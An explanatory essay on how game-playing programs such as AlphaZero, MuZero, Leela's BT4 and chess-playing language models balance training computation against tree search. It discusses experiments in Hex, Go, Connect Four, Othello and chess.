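AlphaZero corrects its network with a much larger search. Suppose the policy network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 100 simulations, which finds that the first move loses a piece a few plies later. The three moves end up with 15%, 75% and 10% of the visits. The program records these shares, uses them to choose a move, and repeats this until the game ends. It then labels every position from the game with the final result, z.

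Training adjusts the network to reduce

(v − z)² − Σ s(a) · log p(a),

where v is the network's value for the position, s(a) is the share of visits that move a received, and p(a) is the probability the policy gives it. The first term pulls the value toward the result of the game, and the second pulls the policy toward the search's choices. The next time a similar position comes up, the policy might give the second move 60% before any search. The same 100 simulations can then explore that move more deeply and find something new. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the same mutual improvement in MuZero, AlphaZero's successor.

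This loop requires a full search at nearly every move of millions of training games. In 2019, DeepMind's researchers thought such planning was necessary in some games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the paper that introduced MuZero, describes methods without planning as far from the state of the art in chess and Go.

### An exchange rate in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved copies throughout training, and had the copies play each other. The best copies matched a program that plays perfectly on these boards.

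Jones trained every network with searches of 64 positions per move, then varied the search during play from one position to 512. On the 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation could make up for about a fifteenfold reduction in search. If that rate holds over the whole range, a network that searches one position needs about 200 times as much training computation to match one that searches 512.

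These are only ratios, and in absolute terms training takes far more computation than search. The largest 9 × 9 network has eight layers of 1,024 units, so one evaluation takes roughly 17 million operations. Cutting the search from 64 positions to about four saves a billion operations per move. Raising training from 10^16 operations to the 10^17 that Jones allowed adds 90 million times that amount. By this rough count, the extra training reduces total computation only after 90 million moves, or a few million games. A popular app might play that many, but a program entered in one tournament would do better to search.

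Jones had expected computation to improve results much more during play than during training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. The computation needed for training also grows quickly with the size of the board. Adding one row and one column multiplied the amount needed for perfect play by seven.

### How deep does the training search have to be?

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) examines the uses of search in MuZero separately, on eight tasks that include Go on a 9 × 9 board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, video games and simulated robot control. Scores in the table are scaled so that full MuZero gets 100% and an untrained network gets 0%.

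| Use of tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None, only one step of look-ahead in training | 46.7% |
| To choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| To compute the policy's training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and during the final test | 100% |

Search during training added 44 points to the median, and search during the test added only 10. But the gains varied widely between tasks, and search during the test was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the program swings a jointed arm upright.

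Hamrick and colleagues also limited the depth of the training search to one, two, three or five steps and then tested the policy network without search. In most tasks the limit made little difference. In Go and Sokoban deeper trees did better, but two steps (two plies in Go) still gave reasonable results. The chain of positions above suggests why so little depth can be enough. A two-ply search ends in positions whose values already reflect earlier training, so the network can build up a longer look-ahead over many updates.

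The Go result comes from a small board and a modest standard of play. Full MuZero won 72% of its games against Pachi, which plays at a strong amateur level. The experiments therefore don't show that searching two plies ahead would be enough to train a network for professional Go or for chess.

### Training without a tree

Boige and colleagues removed the tree search from training. Their program scores the position after every legal move and trains the network toward the best score, as in the update formula above. It usually plays the best-scoring move, but 30% of the time it plays a random one to reach other positions. They compared the program with their own version of AlphaZero, trained on the same number of positions with the same number of updates.

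The experiments used Connect Four and 7 × 7 Hex because perfect programs exist for both, so the error in each network's values could be measured exactly. The values learned from one-ply updates were more accurate than AlphaZero's in both games, even when AlphaZero ran 512 simulations per move in training. One likely reason is that AlphaZero labels each position with the game's final result, which may depend on a mistake made much later.

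In matches against AlphaZero, the program without tree search won about 45% of the points in Connect Four and 69% in Hex. It used at most seven network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, while AlphaZero used 512.

A network that learns from its own estimates can become unstable and stop improving, but none of the 20 training runs in either game did. Boige and colleagues suggest that taking turns may help, though they haven't tested this explanation. If the network overrates a position for one player, the next update makes it underrate the previous position for the other player, so errors may partly cancel instead of building up.

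The method did less well in larger games. In Othello and 9 × 9 Go, the one-ply program lost to MiniZero, a published AlphaZero-style program that searched 200 simulations per move. But MiniZero played better when it used the one-ply program's value network with its own policy and search. The one-ply updates had produced good values that a one-ply search couldn't fully use. Nobody has yet tried this comparison in chess or full-size Go.

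### Beyond imitating a search

A chess network that imitates AlphaZero-style searches may not learn the best way to play without search. A program that searches can try a risky move because it checks the consequences, and its games lead to positions that a weaker player might not reach. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) therefore continued training BT4, the Leela network in which Lin and colleagues traced a missed checkmate. BT4 played against itself without search, and the training program adjusted the network after every batch of moves.

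The program rates each move by how much it changes the player's expected score. If the player's expected score is 0.50 before the move and the opponent's is 0.40 afterwards, the player's has risen to 0.60. The move gained 0.10, so training raises its probability. Used alone, this rule made the network's choice of moves far too narrow. After training, the network put 99.9% of its probability in the starting position on a single sequence of four plies. Moves that are never tried can't be rewarded, so the network stops learning about alternatives.

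The usual remedy rewards the network for spreading its probability over all legal moves, most of which are bad. Miłosz and colleagues instead penalize it for dropping moves that the original network considered promising, a method they named prior-directed exploration. The penalty is

Σ b(a) · log(b(a)/p(a)),

where b(a) is the original network's probability for move a and p(a) is the new one. Suppose the original network divided its probability 80% to 20% between two moves. If the second move falls to 2%, the penalty is 0.30. If it falls to 0.02%, the penalty is 1.20, and it keeps growing as the probability approaches zero. With b and p swapped, as in many language-model training methods, the penalty would rise only from 0.15 to 0.22, and the network could drop the move almost for free.

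The table compares the versions that also played less randomly once a game was decided, along with a network trained directly on puzzle solutions.

| Further training | Puzzles solved | Rating change |
|---|---|---|
| None (original BT4) | 93.9% | – |
| Self-play, no penalty | 94.1% | +10 ± 8 |
| Self-play, spread over all legal moves | 94.9% | −6 ± 8 |
| Self-play, reversed penalty | 94.8% | +16 ± 8 |
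| Self-play, prior-directed | 94.9% | +12 ± 8 |
| Puzzle solutions | 96.8% | −258 ± 9 |

Another prior-directed version gained 17 points, the most of any, but Miłosz and colleagues warn that picking the best of many versions exaggerates the gain. These gains are tiny next to the hundreds of points that a small search adds to a Leela network. The training used only 2,000 updates and about two million positions, so the result is weak evidence of how much a longer run could gain.

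The last row shows that puzzle scores can be a misleading measure of look-ahead. The puzzle-trained network solved the most puzzles but played far worse than the original. It had learned to find a winning tactic in positions that contain one, which is not enough to play a whole game well.

Miłosz and colleagues also looked at 6,840 puzzle positions where the original network chose a wrong move. The prior-directed network chose the right move in 1,595 of them. It fixed about 41% of the mistakes when the original network had given the right move a probability above 30%, but none of the 390 where that probability was below 5%. The further training mostly promoted moves that the original network had already ranked close to first. Search can do more, because it can find a forced win that starts with a move the network gave almost no probability.

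### Language models that search

Language models offer a third way to divide the work between training and search, because they can write out a search as text before choosing a move. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2.7 billion weights on text records of games. Given a chess position, it lists the legal moves with an estimated winning chance for each. It can also write the position after a move, so a tree search can run without a separate program to supply the rules.

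| Search | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2,923 |
| 100 simulations | 2,988 |
| 1,000 simulations | 3,157 |
| 2,000 simulations | 3,209 |

Schultz and colleagues derived these ratings from games against Stockfish at limited strength, so they don't place the model on the human scale.

They then trained the same model on small trees scored by Stockfish, so that it could write the search tree itself in one continuous response. In tests the model considered up to four moves at each turn and looked up to three plies ahead (depth 2 in the paper, which counts the model's first list of moves as depth 0). It produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of positions and played better when it wrote larger trees.

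Training on search written out in ordinary prose has been less successful. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a model with seven billion weights on descriptions of alpha-beta search that put each line and each pruning decision into words, and its play got worse. Training on only the best move, or the best line of four to six plies, worked much better. The researchers suspect that the descriptions contained too many stock phrases and too few informative words about chess. The trees that Schultz and colleagues used, by contrast, consisted almost entirely of positions, moves and scores.

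*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes a training loop closer to AlphaZero's. Its model, QUEEN, has about four billion weights and takes the activations of a Leela network as input. In training, QUEEN explains a position and names three promising moves, then explains the position after each move. Another language model merges these explanations into a better one for the original position, Stockfish filters out bad lines, and QUEEN learns to produce the merged explanation directly. Over seven rounds, its rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697 on a scale based on Lichess. On the same scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol reached 2,071 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 2,201. Each rating comes from only 32 games and could easily be off by 100 points.

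QUEEN is still weaker than the Leela network it reads from, which chooses its moves without writing anything. QUEEN is better at choosing a move than at calculating what follows. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, its first move avoided a serious mistake 92% of the time, but the whole line it predicted avoided one only 69% of the time.

### Why the best engines still search

Trained values are least reliable in positions training rarely reached. Hamrick and colleagues showed this by replacing MuZero's tree search with one that tried every move equally. In Sokoban, the program then played much worse than if it had followed its policy without searching, even with an exact simulator of the puzzle. The value network had learned mostly from good moves and badly misjudged the positions after poor ones, where a full-width search spends most of its time. The random moves in Boige and colleagues' training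 may be one reason their one-ply program could score every legal move reliably.

Long forced lines are another weak point. Miłosz and colleagues counted a checkmate puzzle as solved only if every move by the winning side kept a forced mate, even if it wasn't the shortest. The original BT4 solved 99.9% of mates in one, 92.6% of mates in three, 77.2% of mates in four and 58.0% of mates in five. Longer mates give BT4 more chances to go wrong, but if a mate in five is no harder than a mate in four after the correct first move, BT4 finds that first move only about 75% of the time. A full-width search to nine plies would find all of these mates.

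A larger network can store more, but it needs more training and takes longer to evaluate each position. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes experiments by Neumann and Gros in Connect Four and Pentago. Strength rose predictably with network size and training, and each training budget had a best network size. In Jones's Hex experiments, each network's strength levelled off as it searched more, and better-trained networks levelled off at a higher rating.

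Training and search both have diminishing returns, so a program gains more from combining them than from relying on one. Chess players also have minutes to think about a move, which an engine would waste if it replied after one evaluation. The best engines therefore use training to get more information from each position they search, and search to check positions where training is likely to be wrong. The results from Othello and Go suggest that engines may not need tree search during training. They could learn their values from one-ply updates, which take little computation, and use tree search only during play.
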